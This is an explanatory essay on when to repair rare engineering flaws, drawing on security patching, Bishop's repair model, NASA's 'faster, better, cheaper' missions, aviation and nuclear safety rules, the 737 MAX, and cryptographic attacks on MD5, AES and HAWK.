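The risk of adding new faults is another reason to prefer a single design fix over many patches. If each patch has a 7% chance of adding a fault, a team that makes ten patches has about a 52% chance of adding at least one. A design fix that made all ten patches unnecessary would be less likely to add a fault, even if its chance of adding one were 20%.

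Replacing a design helps only when the flaws have a common cause. Replacing a probe's whole method of checking numbers to remove one misplaced comparison would change far more code than the fault justified. Redesign also becomes harder as a project goes on, because other engineers will have built on the part that needs to change. How much work a repair takes therefore depends partly on whether the strange crash comes from a wrong design or a wrong line of code, which was Yudkowsky's original question.

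### Flaws that attackers leave alone

People responsible for computer security often argue for fixing only some flaws. Attackers are known to have used only a small minority of the vulnerabilities that researchers publish, so a company that patches all of them will spend most of its effort on flaws that nobody would have exploited.

That saves work only if the company can tell which vulnerabilities attackers will exploit. Suppose attackers will exploit 50 of the next 1,000. A company that patches 50 at random will catch two or three of them. To do better, it needs information such as whether someone has already published a working attack or whether the vulnerable program is reachable from the internet.

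A low rate of exploitation may also be a result of patching. If most companies install a fix within days, attackers have little reason to develop an attack on that flaw, and the fix then looks unnecessary. The exploitation rate on unpatched machines is a more useful measure. Even there, attackers may have ignored the flaw because they found an easier way in, which the next patch will close. Defenders also miss some attacks, so some vulnerabilities with no recorded victims may have been exploited.

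An AI model such as Mythos Preview can find faults that human reviewers missed for decades, but somebody still has to decide what to do about each one, then write, test and install any repair. At Jones's rate, repairing 1,000 such faults would add about 70 new ones. This gives companies more reason to set priorities, but it is now less safe to assume that an obscure flaw will stay obscure, because attackers can use AI models to search the same code.

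### Precautions that nobody can refute

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, thinks security advice has a deeper problem. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) starts from the fact that a break-in shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. A system that has gone years without a break-in may not yet have been attacked by someone able to break into it.

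Suppose an expert claims that a precaution is necessary, meaning that every system without it is insecure. To refute this, someone would have to find a system that is secure without the precaution. Nobody can observe that a system is secure, so no evidence could refute the claim. By contrast, one successful attack is enough to refute a claim that a precaution is sufficient.

Evidence can therefore show only that people need more precautions, never fewer. Herley mentions using a password of six lower-case letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble. This doesn't disprove the advice that such passwords are insecure, because somebody could still guess his tomorrow.

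Experts sometimes make only the weaker claim that a bad outcome *can* happen without the precaution. Herley replies that this is true by definition, since anything that isn't impossible can happen. Experts may also say only that the precaution improves security. If a comparison then finds no difference between people who take it and people who don't, they can still say that the right sort of attack has not happened yet.

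Herley thinks that useless precautions accumulate as a result, and that nobody can rank them. In a survey, 231 security experts disagreed widely about which advice mattered most for ordinary users. Some of the advice is impossible to follow, such as using a different random password for every account. With 100 accounts and a modest 40 bits per password, a user would have to remember 4,000 bits for the passwords and another 525 for which password belongs to which account, which is like memorizing pi to 1,362 places. Herley concludes that most users stop listening to the advice.

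The claim that any exotic failure shows a design is unsafe has the form that Herley objects to. Even if the planets never line up and the probe works perfectly for 20 years, the programmer who insisted on the repair can still say that the original design was unsafe. A successful mission therefore can't count as evidence that the repair was a waste of time.

Herley allows for some good replies, though. Lifeboats make no difference to passengers unless the ship sinks, so a precaution may be valuable even if years of records show no benefit. And if an attack affects one user in a million each year, researchers would have to follow millions of people for several years to see whether a precaution made any difference. An engineer who repairs a rare fault in a reactor's shutdown system could make the same defence, and would often be right.

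He also distinguishes one-time effort from recurring effort. A password rule takes up every user's time for as long as it lasts, so a mistaken rule is very wasteful. Proving a key-exchange method secure takes a lot of work at the start and much less later. Most design fixes are closer to the proof, but patches often take recurring effort because somebody has to install and check each one on every machine.

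Organisations do sometimes drop precautions. NIST's current standard tells them not to require periodic password changes unless there is evidence of theft, and not to require particular mixtures of characters. Both requirements had been standard advice for years. Herley is right that no single observation could refute that advice, but organisations can still abandon a precaution when its drawbacks become more obvious than its benefits.

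His own remedy is to state the conditions under which a precaution should make a visible difference. The programmer of the space probe can easily do this by predicting that the operating system will crash if the seven stored positions are equal, and that it won't after the repair. An engineer can check both predictions in a few minutes by loading those numbers into a copy of the computer on the ground. A longer run of ordinary tests might show whether the repair had broken anything else.

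## How do the cost of failure and the chance of a second attempt change the answer?

Even a repair that an engineer can check in a few minutes takes some work and carries some risk, so it is worth making only if it prevents more harm than it causes. Engineers can compare the two with a simple rule. They should fix a flaw when:

qL > C + bM

Here q is the chance that the flaw causes a failure during the system's life, and L is the loss from that failure. C is the cost of making the fix, b is the chance that the fix is bad, and M is the average loss from a bad fix. The left side is the expected loss if engineers leave the flaw alone, and the right side is the expected cost of fixing it.

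### One bug in two products

Suppose programmers find the same bug in a word processor and in a space probe. In either product, the fix would take $5,000 of work and have a 2% chance of going wrong, which would cost $100,000 on average, so the expected cost of fixing the bug is $5,000 + 0.02 × $100,000 = $7,000. The programmers estimate a one-in-a-million chance that the bug ever causes a failure. A failure in the word processor would destroy $1,000 worth of documents, while a failure in the probe would lose the craft, which is worth $100 million, as in Arbital's example.

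| | Word processor | Space probe |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a failure | $1,000 | $100 million |
| Expected loss if the estimate is sound | $0.001 | $100 |
| Expected loss with a 1% chance that it is unsound | $0.10 | $10,100 |
| Expected cost of fixing | $7,000 | $7,000 |

At first sight, the programmers should leave the bug alone in both products. But their estimate may rest on a mistake. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it does, and that the true chance of failure would then be 1%. With the correction that Ord and colleagues applied to particle colliders, the chance of failure becomes:

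q = 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000101

The probe's expected loss rises to about $10,100, which is more than the cost of fixing the bug. The word processor's rises to 10 cents.

Nearly all of the probe's $10,100 expected loss comes from the 1% chance that the programmers' estimate is wrong. If they worked harder and cut the original estimate from one in a million to one in a billion, they would reduce the expected loss by only $99, so they would do better to look for ways the estimate could be wrong.

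This is a reason to treat the probe more strictly even if the bug is an isolated slip in a sound design. But the result depends on how likely the bug would be to cause a failure if the estimate were unsound. If that chance were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, the expected loss would be about $200, and the programmers should leave the bug alone.

### When the repair could cause the same disaster

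A bad fix could also lose the probe. If one bad fix in 1,000 destroys the probe and the others do no harm, the programmers should expect an average loss of $100,000. If more than about one in 390 destroyed it, fixing the bug would cost more than leaving it, even with the doubt included.

Raising the stakes doesn't remove this problem. Let r be the chance that a bad fix causes the same loss as the original failure, so that M = rL. Dividing the rule by L gives:

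q > C/L + br

As L grows, C/L approaches zero and the rule becomes q > br. If a failure would be catastrophic enough, the cost of the repair stops mattering, but engineers still have to judge whether the flaw or the repair is more likely to cause it. With the figures above, the repair makes the probe safer only if fewer than about one bad fix in 200 would be fatal. High stakes therefore justify spending a lot on testing a repair, but not making one that nobody has time to test.

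Added protection can carry the same risk. In 1987 the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky and a doctoral student, Elizabeth Nichols, wrote in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that one of the chief threats to safety was people's failure to recognise how the safety systems that American nuclear plants had accumulated could interfere with one another.

### Waiting for a complaint

The makers of the word processor could also wait and see. Suppose they have a million customers, and the one-in-a-million estimate is each customer's chance of suffering the failure. If the estimate is sound, they should expect one failure. If it is unsound and the true chance is 1%, they should expect 10,000. With a 1% chance that the estimate is unsound, the average is about 101 failures, which would cost $101,000, so by the rule they should fix the bug at once.

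But they wouldn't sit through 10,000 failures. If they repaired the bug after ten complaints, the bad case would cost $10,000 in lost documents and $7,000 for the repair, instead of $10 million. The expected cost of waiting is then:

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $17,000 = $1,160

This is much less than the $7,000 it would cost to fix the bug now. The probe's programmers can't save money by waiting for a complaint, because they would first learn of the bug by losing the probe.

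### Repair after failure

In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop (2013) calculated how much safety engineers gain from being able to repair software in service. He began by noting that realistic testing can show, at best, that a flight system fails dangerously no more than about once in 10,000 hours, whereas the target is once in a billion hours. If each of 100 critical systems on every airliner failed catastrophically once in 10,000 hours, the world's jets would have about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. They actually had about 40 accidents a year from all causes.

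Bishop thought that safety arguments should take account of repairs, and of the pilots and backup systems that stop most failures from becoming accidents. In his model, engineers try to remove a fault each time it causes a failure. They succeed if they diagnose the fault and then repair it correctly, so the chance of success is:

p_fix = p_diag × p_repair

The chance that the fault causes exactly n failures is the chance that the first n − 1 attempts fail and the next one works, which is (1 − p_fix)^(n−1) × p_fix. Multiplying each n by its probability and adding the results gives the average number of failures:

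Σ n × (1 − p_fix)^(n−1) × p_fix = 1/p_fix

A system that starts with N dangerous faults should therefore have no more than N/p_fix failures on average. If each failure has a chance p_acc of causing an accident, then:

expected accidents ≤ N × p_acc / p_fix

Bishop applied this to an imaginary flight system with one dangerous fault. He assumed that one failure in 1,000 would cause an accident and that engineers would have a 10% chance of removing the fault after each failure. He set the chance of removal low because investigators have to reconstruct what happened in flight from recorded data. These assumptions give an expected ten failures and 0.01 accidents over the lifetime of the whole fleet.

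The failure rate doesn't appear in the formula. A fault that causes a failure every week and one that does so every ten years will both cause ten failures on average if the fleet flies for long enough. So engineers can badly misjudge how often a fault will cause a failure without affecting the limit on accidents. In the probe example, by contrast, that misjudgement accounted for nearly all of the expected loss.

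The formula assumes that airlines ground the fleet after each failure until engineers have tried to fix the fault. Bishop also worked out what happens if the aircraft keep flying. He supposed that the manufacturer sells ten units a month, that each is in use 60% of the time, and that the software fails once in 10,000 hours:

| Time needed for a repair | Expected failures | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|
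| None | 10 | 0.010 |
| 1 month | 13 | 0.013 |
| 2 months | 17 | 0.017 |
| 3 months | 21 | 0.021 |

This fleet would have ten failures in about seven months. The total would more than double in the next three months because the fleet keeps growing while the engineers work. The manufacturer could reduce this effect by selling fewer units during a trial period.

Bishop calculated that a three-month delay would give an average of 1.3 accidents per billion flying hours over five years. He seems to have made a mistake, because his formula gives the fleet only half as many hours as he used. Correcting this raises the figure to about 2.7, still far below the 100 he would expect without repairs.

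The model also assumes that repairs don't introduce new faults, which is optimistic. But if 7% of repairs added a fault as dangerous as the original, the expected number of accidents would rise by only about 8%, since engineers would get the same chances to remove the new fault.

Bishop admitted that early users could face a greater risk. Until engineers find the fault, passengers on the first aircraft face the original rate of 100 accidents per billion hours, and the average is low because people who fly later face less risk. He also wrote that safety standards, certifiers and regulators did not accept this kind of argument. He hoped they might accept it as support for a claim that the critical software has no faults. If that claim were wrong, there would still be about a 98% chance that the fault never caused an accident.

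### When the first failure is the last

Bishop's result is reassuring mainly because so few failures cause accidents. If every failure caused an accident (p_acc = 1), the ten expected failures would mean ten expected accidents. An aircraft manufacturer might survive ten crashes and learn from them, though regulators would probably ground the aircraft long before the tenth.

A *one-shot system* is one whose first serious failure leaves no second attempt. Its engineers can't use Bishop's formula to argue that it is safe. Even if they were certain to repair any fault after one failure, the formula would only limit them to one accident, and the system's safety depends on avoiding the first.

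At Bishop's rate of one failure in 10,000 hours, a probe on a 10,000-hour mission (about 14 months) would have a 63% chance of failing (1 − e^(−1)). To reduce this to 1%, its engineers would have to cut the rate to about one failure in a million hours. They therefore have to know the failure rate, which Bishop could leave out, and testing can't measure it if it is too low. This seems to be the best reason for Yudkowsky's demand that engineers find and fix faults in advance.

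A probe can get a second attempt after some crashes. If its computer restarts safely after 999 crashes in 1,000, the expected loss from the bug falls from $10,100 to about $10, and the programmers can leave it alone. But this works only if the cause of the crash has gone by the time the computer restarts. If the planets were still in line, the computer would crash again.

### Wildavsky's case for making mistakes

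Wildavsky made the best-known argument for relying on second attempts, most fully in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means preventing harm before it happens, with resilience, which means learning from harm and recovering from it. He thought society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but that resilience was usually better.

Wildavsky had already given the main reasons in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He objected to a standard that would allow people to try something new only if they could guarantee that nothing would go wrong, which the steam engine would never have met. He argued that people learn by making errors, so fewer trials leave more errors uncorrected. Proving that no harm will occur is also extremely expensive, because it means ruling out one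 hypothetical danger after another. He preferred to guard against the most likely or most serious dangers and deal with the rest as they arose.

Anticipation also takes a lot of knowledge. In an article on the economics website Econlib, Wildavsky and his co-author Adam Wildavsky explained that people have to know what will go wrong, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience takes less foresight, but people need money, skills and organisation in reserve to respond to surprises.

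In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of the book, Short (1990) explains that Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people could predict what would change and knew what to do about it. Programmers who have found a bug often know what triggers it and how to remove it. Wildavsky's argument is therefore stronger against an endless search for unknown faults than against repairing a known one.

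In the letter, Wildavsky also rejected acting conservatively to be on the safe side. People who assess a risk already multiply the chance of each outcome by how bad it would be, so adding extra caution afterwards counts the harm twice. This is a fair objection to adding caution to the decision rule, which already includes the probe's $100 million value. But it doesn't apply to the 1% chance that the estimate is unsound, because the programmers include that to get the probability right and would do so however little was at stake.

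The obvious reply to Wildavsky is that people can learn only from errors they survive. Short argued that preferring resilience in nearly every case rested on questionable and possibly dangerous assumptions. He worried that the natural world might be nearing a point where it could not recover from the damage done to it. He also questioned the fairness of this approach, since vague benefits to society are little comfort to people harmed by somebody else's trial and error. The same concern applies to passengers on the first aircraft in Bishop's fleet.

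Wildavsky accepted part of this reply. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that if the slightest error could spread into a catastrophe, people would have to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover". But they added that the disasters people can imagine are potentially limitless, and that society could use up its resources preparing for ones that never come. So both sides think that unrecoverable errors call for foresight, but they disagree about how many errors are unrecoverable.

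According to Short, Wildavsky also held that a whole system stays safe because its parts take risks. In an economy, for example, when one company fails, the others carry on and can learn from it. This argument works only if the parts can fail separately, so it could apply to a space agency with many spacecraft but not to a lone spacecraft that breaks when one component fails.

### "Faster, better, cheaper"

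NASA tried something close to Wildavsky's approach in the 1990s. In 1992 its new administrator, Daniel Goldin, asked for "faster, better, cheaper" missions, and the agency began to build smaller spacecraft and launch them more often. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Report* (2000) said that this spread the risk over more missions and gave engineers more chances to use what they had learned from earlier ones.

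*Faster, Better, Cheaper Revisited* (Ward, 2010) draws on a book by the space historian Howard McCurdy to count the results of NASA's 16 "faster, better, cheaper" missions. Nine of the first ten succeeded, including Mars Pathfinder, which put a small rover on Mars for a fifteenth of the price of the Viking mission two decades earlier. Another, the probe NEAR, cost $122 million instead of the expected $200 million and landed on an asteroid, although it was not designed to land. But NASA lost four of the five missions in 1999, which brought the total to ten successes and six failures.

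Ward, an officer in the US Air Force, thought NASA should have been pleased with ten successes in 16 missions, because all 16 together cost less than Cassini, a single large mission to Saturn. He argued that success per dollar matters more than success per attempt, so he would have accepted another 10,000 failures if the total cost had stayed the same.

How successful NASA's missions look depends heavily on the measure. According to NASA's *Enhancing Mission Success* (2000), about two in three of the missions that pushed the boundaries of the new approach succeeded, but more than 97% of the money NASA had put into flight missions went to successful ones, because the craft it lost were mostly cheap.

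Ward's measure works only if the successes are worth about as much as what NASA gave up. Ten small spacecraft may not be able to do the work of one Cassini, though Ward quotes McCurdy's judgement that the losses in capability were modest.

### Why the missions failed

The losses in 1999 included both halves of the Mars '98 project. Mars Climate Orbiter, which cost $125 million according to the Los Angeles Times (2000), entered the Martian atmosphere in September after the mix-up over units. Mars Polar Lander disappeared in December with two small probes it was carrying. Government Executive's *Faster and Cheaper, but Not Better* (2000) puts the lander at $165 million and the probes at $28 million.

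NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) gives premature engine shutdown as the most probable cause of the Mars Polar Lander's failure. When the legs unfolded during the descent, their sensors probably sent a brief false touchdown signal, which led the software to shut off the engines, and the lander fell. False signals from such sensors are not uncommon, but nobody had required the software to clear them. A test of the whole system could have revealed the problem, but engineers had wired the sensors incorrectly and did not repeat the test after correcting the wiring.

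The decision rule suggests that skipping this test was a mistake. If repeating it would have cost $1 million, the test was worth running as long as it had at least about a 0.6% chance of saving the $165 million lander.

These were ordinary mistakes, which gives some support to the view that engineers should worry about common errors before exotic ones. Tony Spear, who had managed Pathfinder, reached a similar conclusion in his review for Goldin, *NASA FBC Task Final Report*. He attributed most of the decade's failures to poor communication and to mistakes in engineering and management, rather than to exotic technology or the unknown conditions of space. Goldin had told staff that it was "OK to fail", but Spear wrote that this meant failing at something difficult and valuable, and that failing through mistakes was "not tolerable".

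Spear also thought that NASA had set some of the later missions too hard a challenge for their budgets. The dates fit this explanation, since four of the six failures were among the five missions in 1999. If the failures had fallen at random among all 16 missions, the chance of four or more in that year would have been only about 4%. The Mars '98 budget also fits. In 1999 dollars, Pathfinder cost about $200 million to develop, while Mars '98 cost about $190 million and had an orbiter, a lander and about three times as much science. The reviewers estimated that Mars '98 was underfunded by at least 30%.

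NASA also learned less between missions than the approach required. When the orbiter was lost, the lander was only ten weeks from Mars. Like Bishop's airlines, NASA was still flying while its engineers looked for the cause of the last failure. The lander had also been designed to send no data during its descent. The reviewers called this a major mistake because engineers could not apply lessons from the craft's performance to later missions. In Bishop's terms, NASA still had second attempts but had reduced p_diag, the chance of finding out what went wrong.

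### What NASA concluded

None of the reviewers wanted NASA to give up cheap missions. The Mars team called the approach effective "if properly applied" and thought it unrealistic to expect every mission to succeed. But they also called space flight a "one strike and you are out" activity in which a single mistake can undo thousands of things done correctly. They wanted more testing, more independent checks and larger margins. They also wanted NASA to miss a launch if the craft wasn't ready, even though the next chance to reach Mars would be about 26 months later.

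NASA accepted the criticism. "We found the boundary, and we are stepping back from that boundary," NASA's Edward Weiler said in the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*. Dillon and Madsen (2015) note in *Faster-Better-Cheaper Projects* that people came to see the approach as a failed experiment after the two Mars losses, although many early missions had met their objectives at much lower cost.

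Like Cassini, these cheap craft were out of a repair crew's reach after launch, but NASA had more left after losing one. Suppose it could spend the same money on 16 small missions, each with a 63% chance of success, or on one large mission with a 95% chance. The large mission has a 5% chance of leaving NASA with nothing. If the small missions fail independently, the chance of losing all 16 is about one in eight million. The real chance would be higher, because missions can share managers, contractors and mistakes, as the two Mars '98 craft did.

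Engineers on the large mission should therefore be stricter about each flaw. If their craft is worth 16 times as much as a small one and a repair costs the same, including the risk of a bad fix, they should repair a flaw at a sixteenth of the probability of loss that would justify the repair on the small craft. NASA's later review also allowed the acceptable risk to vary with a mission's cost, complexity and national importance, and contrasted human space flight with small science missions. Ward admitted that his offer of 10,000 extra failures would be unattractive with people on board.

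## Where do aviation, nuclear power and cryptography draw the line?

NASA can set the acceptable risk separately for each mission, but most industries follow general rules. Aviation, nuclear power and cryptography each allow some arguments that a failure will not happen and forbid others.

### Aviation rules out single failures

Systems on American airliners must meet 14 CFR 25.1309, a federal rule that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) amended in August 2024. Under the rule, a catastrophic failure, meaning one that would kill more than one person and usually destroy the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the notice that contains the amended rule, regulators inadvertently removed the second condition in 1970, but manufacturers kept following it.

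The FAA's guidance on the rule, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), puts "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion per flight hour. The figure comes from Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted Concorde's systems to cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion.

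The FAA also defines an extremely improbable failure as one that nobody expects to happen during the entire life of all aircraft of that type. The two definitions are consistent for a small fleet. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) gives the example of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. If 100 possible failures each had a rate of one in a billion hours, the fleet would have one disaster on average. But a fleet of 5,000 aircraft would fly about 500 million hours and have 50. The FAA replies that its figures are not accident targets and that the safety achieved in service has been acceptable. It also refuses to accept the number alone if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

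Aircraft designers have to assume that any single component will fail during any flight, "regardless of its probability". A manufacturer therefore can't justify a design in which one broken valve would crash the aircraft by arguing that the valve breaks once in a trillion hours.

The rule lets manufacturers use probability for combinations of failures. Suppose an aircraft will crash only if two independent parts fail during the same one-hour flight, and each part fails once in 100,000 hours. The chance of a crash is then one in 10 billion. Engineers can measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 hours, but Butler and Finelli showed that they can't test a claim of one in a billion. Manufacturers can therefore support a probability too small to test by multiplying larger ones that they can measure.

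This only works if the failures are independent, so the FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. By that definition, the simultaneous shutdown of the three flight control computers in Taipei was a single failure.

The amended rule is also stricter about failures that can stay hidden for more than one flight. If a hidden failure and one other could together destroy the aircraft, the manufacturer must show that adding more protection is impractical. The chance that the hidden failure is present must be no more than 1 in 1,000, and the risk of disaster once it is present must be no more than about one in 100,000 hours. The FAA's example is Lauda Air Flight 004, which crashed in 1991 (dated 1994 in the FAA's notice) after a thrust reverser opened in flight. Regulators then required a third lock on the reverser, so that three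 failures would have to coincide instead of two.

The FAA will disregard a single failure only if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it "simply would not occur". Manufacturers have to show this by explaining what prevents the failure, as the physicists did with the black holes at CERN, and may not use probabilities.

### Grading the work instead of the software

Software doesn't wear out, so it has no failure rate in the sense that a valve does. A program with a mistake in it will fail every time the circumstances that trigger it arise. The FAA asks developers to do more work on software that could do more harm, rather than asking for a failure rate.

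The FAA's *AC 20-115D* recognises the industry standard DO-178C, which sets objectives for planning, writing and checking software and describes the evidence that developers need for each. Rapita Systems, a company that sells tools for this work, lists no objectives for software that can't affect safety, 26 for software whose failure would be minor, 62 for major, 69 for hazardous and 71 for catastrophic.

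The FAA allows a major failure about once in 100,000 hours and a catastrophic one about once in a billion, but Rushby points out that nobody has shown that the extra objectives make software 10,000 times more reliable. In the previous edition of the standard, a single objective separated the hazardous level from the catastrophic one.

DO-178C accepts that its levels don't correspond to failure rates. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) defends this position with the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If the program started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failing by the end of 28 February 2020, and would have failed the next day. Other industries do accept running time as evidence. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety systems, includes a method that would support its strictest level after 4.6 billion failure-free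 hours, or about 525,000 years for a single running copy.

Developers don't have to fix every known fault. The FAA has guidance on managing problem reports that are still open when a manufacturer seeks approval, much as NASA has a procedure for deferring defects.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

All these requirements depend on how severe the manufacturer thinks a failure could be. Boeing gave the 737 MAX a program called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time.

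Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major". *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the American accident investigation agency NTSB, explains that Boeing assumed pilots would recognise the problem and correct it promptly. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS controlled. But it didn't simulate the broken sensor, which would also have set off a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude.

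On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault and landed safely after switching off automatic stabiliser control. On 10 March 2019, another bad sensor reading led to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which killed 157 people.

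If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, it could not have relied on one sensor. The text of the rule at the time did not include the condition that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, but applying that condition was standard practice. By classifying the failure as major, Boeing avoided the condition and accepted a failure rate 10,000 times higher.

Boeing had reason to doubt its assumption in 2012, when a company test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation during development and concluded that the result could be catastrophic, according to Fortune (2020). Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds, Courthouse News reported.

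Boeing rewrote the software to compare both sensors, activate only once for each event, and leave the pilots enough control to recover. The FAA (2020) spent more than 60,000 hours on its review, which uncovered an "extremely remote" computer failure that pilots would have had to correct quickly. The rule allows a failure that rare if it is no worse than hazardous, but not if a slow response would make it catastrophic. Boeing added a monitor to detect and stop the false commands from this failure, so this time safety did not depend on the pilots reacting fast enough.

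### Nuclear power after Fukushima

Nuclear engineers traditionally begin with a list of design-basis events, such as a broken cooling pipe, a loss of outside power or an earthquake of a certain size. The plant has to withstand each event without releasing more radiation than the regulator allows. Its safety systems must still work if any one component also fails during the event, which is similar to the aviation rule. But the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lets designers leave out the failure of some components without moving parts if they can show with high confidence that such a failure is very unlikely.

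This approach gives little protection against events worse than those on the list. The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had defences against a tsunami of about 6 metres. In 2008 its owner, TEPCO, calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, but its managers doubted the earthquake model behind the figure and asked for more study. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami of about 14 metres disabled most of the plant's backup equipment, flooding the emergency generators and electrical switchboards, and three reactors melted down.

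In 2012 the American nuclear regulator ordered plants to prepare for losing all their normal and emergency alternating current and their usual source of cooling water, whatever the cause. Plants now keep portable pumps and generators for this purpose, and operators no longer have to agree on which disaster could cut off the power before they prepare for losing it. But in 2019 the regulator's commissioners voted three to two against requiring plants to protect this equipment against newly calculated floods and earthquakes, which reopened the question of how likely such disasters are.

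Under the IAEA's design requirements, as revised in 2016, designers of new nuclear plants have to consider accidents beyond the design basis, including those that melt the fuel, and leave a margin for natural hazards larger than those they planned for. They also have to "practically eliminate" any sequence of events that could cause an early or large release of radiation. The IAEA considers a condition practically eliminated if it is physically impossible, or if designers can say with high confidence that it is extremely unlikely.

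Some designers fill a reactor's containment with nitrogen to prevent hydrogen explosions, because hydrogen can't burn without oxygen. At Fukushima, this made an explosion physically impossible inside the containments, but the designers had considered only that space. Hydrogen leaked into the surrounding buildings, which contained ordinary air, and three of them exploded.

The second half of the definition covers failures that no safety system could contain, such as the sudden rupture of the steel vessel around the reactor core. Engineers can't add a second vessel, so they rely on good steel, careful manufacture and regular inspection. An association of western European regulators said in 2013 that designers can't claim practical elimination just by calculating a probability below some cut-off. Even if the probability is very low, they should make any reasonably practicable improvement. This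 is close to Yudkowsky's position, except that "reasonably practicable" allows designers to consider the cost.

### Cryptography counts attacks that nobody can carry out

Anyone can, in principle, break a cipher by trying every possible key, which cryptographers call brute force. If a researcher finds a method that takes less work, cryptographers count it against the cipher even if no computer could finish the calculation. They don't wait for a practical attack because they can't estimate how likely somebody is to improve the method.

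People usually defend this strictness by citing the history of MD5. Ronald Rivest published MD5 in 1992 to turn a file of any length into a 128-bit hash. People often sign the hash instead of the file, so a forger who can make a collision, meaning two files with the same hash, can get a signature on one and use it for the other. Finding a collision by brute force takes about 2^64 attempts.

In 1993, Bert den Boer and Antoon Bosselaers found a collision in part of MD5, but only by using two different starting values, which the real function never does. In 1996, Hans Dobbertin found one using a single starting value, but not the one MD5 uses. MD5's users could still correctly say that nobody had produced a collision in the complete function. Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues did so in August 2004. In December 2008, another team used about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to forge a certificate that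 would have let them impersonate any secure website. In 2012, researchers discovered that a forged Microsoft certificate had made Flame, a spying program, look like a Windows update.

The first real MD5 collision therefore came 11 years after the first theoretical weakness was found, and a real attack was discovered after 19 years. But another weakness in MD5 is still only theoretical. In 2009, researchers found a way to work backwards from a hash to a matching file in about 2^123 steps instead of 2^128, which is still far too many to carry out.

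AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic, has a similar weakness. In 2011, Andrey Bogdanov and his colleagues showed how to find a 128-bit AES key in about 2^126.1 steps. A machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try all 2^128 keys, and the new method would reduce this to about 3 trillion. Nobody replaced AES, and NIST, the American standards agency, kept the cipher after reviewing it in 2021. Cryptographers recorded the attack as a real flaw but judged the remaining safety margin large enough.

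### HAWK

HAWK was a proposed method for signing digital messages, designed so that even a quantum computer could not forge a signature. It had reached the third round of a NIST competition, and many people saw it as a successor to an earlier scheme, Falcon, according to *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026). On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* announced an attack on HAWK that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew their scheme the next day, The Hacker News (2026) reported.

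HAWK's security depended on how hard it is to find certain short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) uses a hidden symmetry to reduce this to finding shortest vectors in only 257 dimensions for the version with n = 512. The attack roughly halves the block size, a measure of how much of the lattice an attacker has to handle at once. The work grows exponentially with the block size, so halving it reduces 2^128 steps to something like 2^64.

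The HAWK signature scheme had a mathematical proof that anyone who could forge a signature could also solve the underlying problem. *Summary of the HAWK attack* explains that the proof was correct, but the designers had overestimated how hard the problem was. Five months earlier, Mattsson (2026), in *High‑level comments on additional signature schemes*, had listed HAWK's disadvantages as its immaturity and its reliance on this problem.

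The designers might have repaired HAWK by making its keys much larger, but people wanted it mainly because it was compact. Withdrawing it was easy because nobody had to replace equipment or re-sign documents. Mattsson expected no final standard from the competition until around 2030. In December 2025, he had also written that people should treat the competing schemes as future optimisations and keep using those NIST had already approved (in a discussion that began with Heiser (2025), *Thoughts about Cloudflare's "State of the post-quantum internet in 2025"*). If HAWK had been in millions of devices, its designers would have had to weigh the attack against years of replacement work, and users would have been exposed in the meantime.

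### Why the rules differ

Much of the difference between cryptography and aviation comes from attackers. Nobody picks the worst possible flight for a valve to break on, so its past failure rate is a reasonable guide to the future. The FAA leaves sabotage out of the external events manufacturers must consider under this rule. Cryptographers have no such failure rate, because a method of attack that nobody has thought of yet may soon be available to everyone. They still accept arguments from probability about pure chance, such as the risk that someone guesses a 128-bit key.

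Nuclear engineers have few records of the largest tsunamis, so they can measure how often pumps fail much better than how often a wave exceeds 14 metres. This helps explain why regulators now ask plants to prepare for losing power from any cause. Tsunamis involve no intelligent opponent, and governments cover deliberate attacks on nuclear plants under separate security rules.

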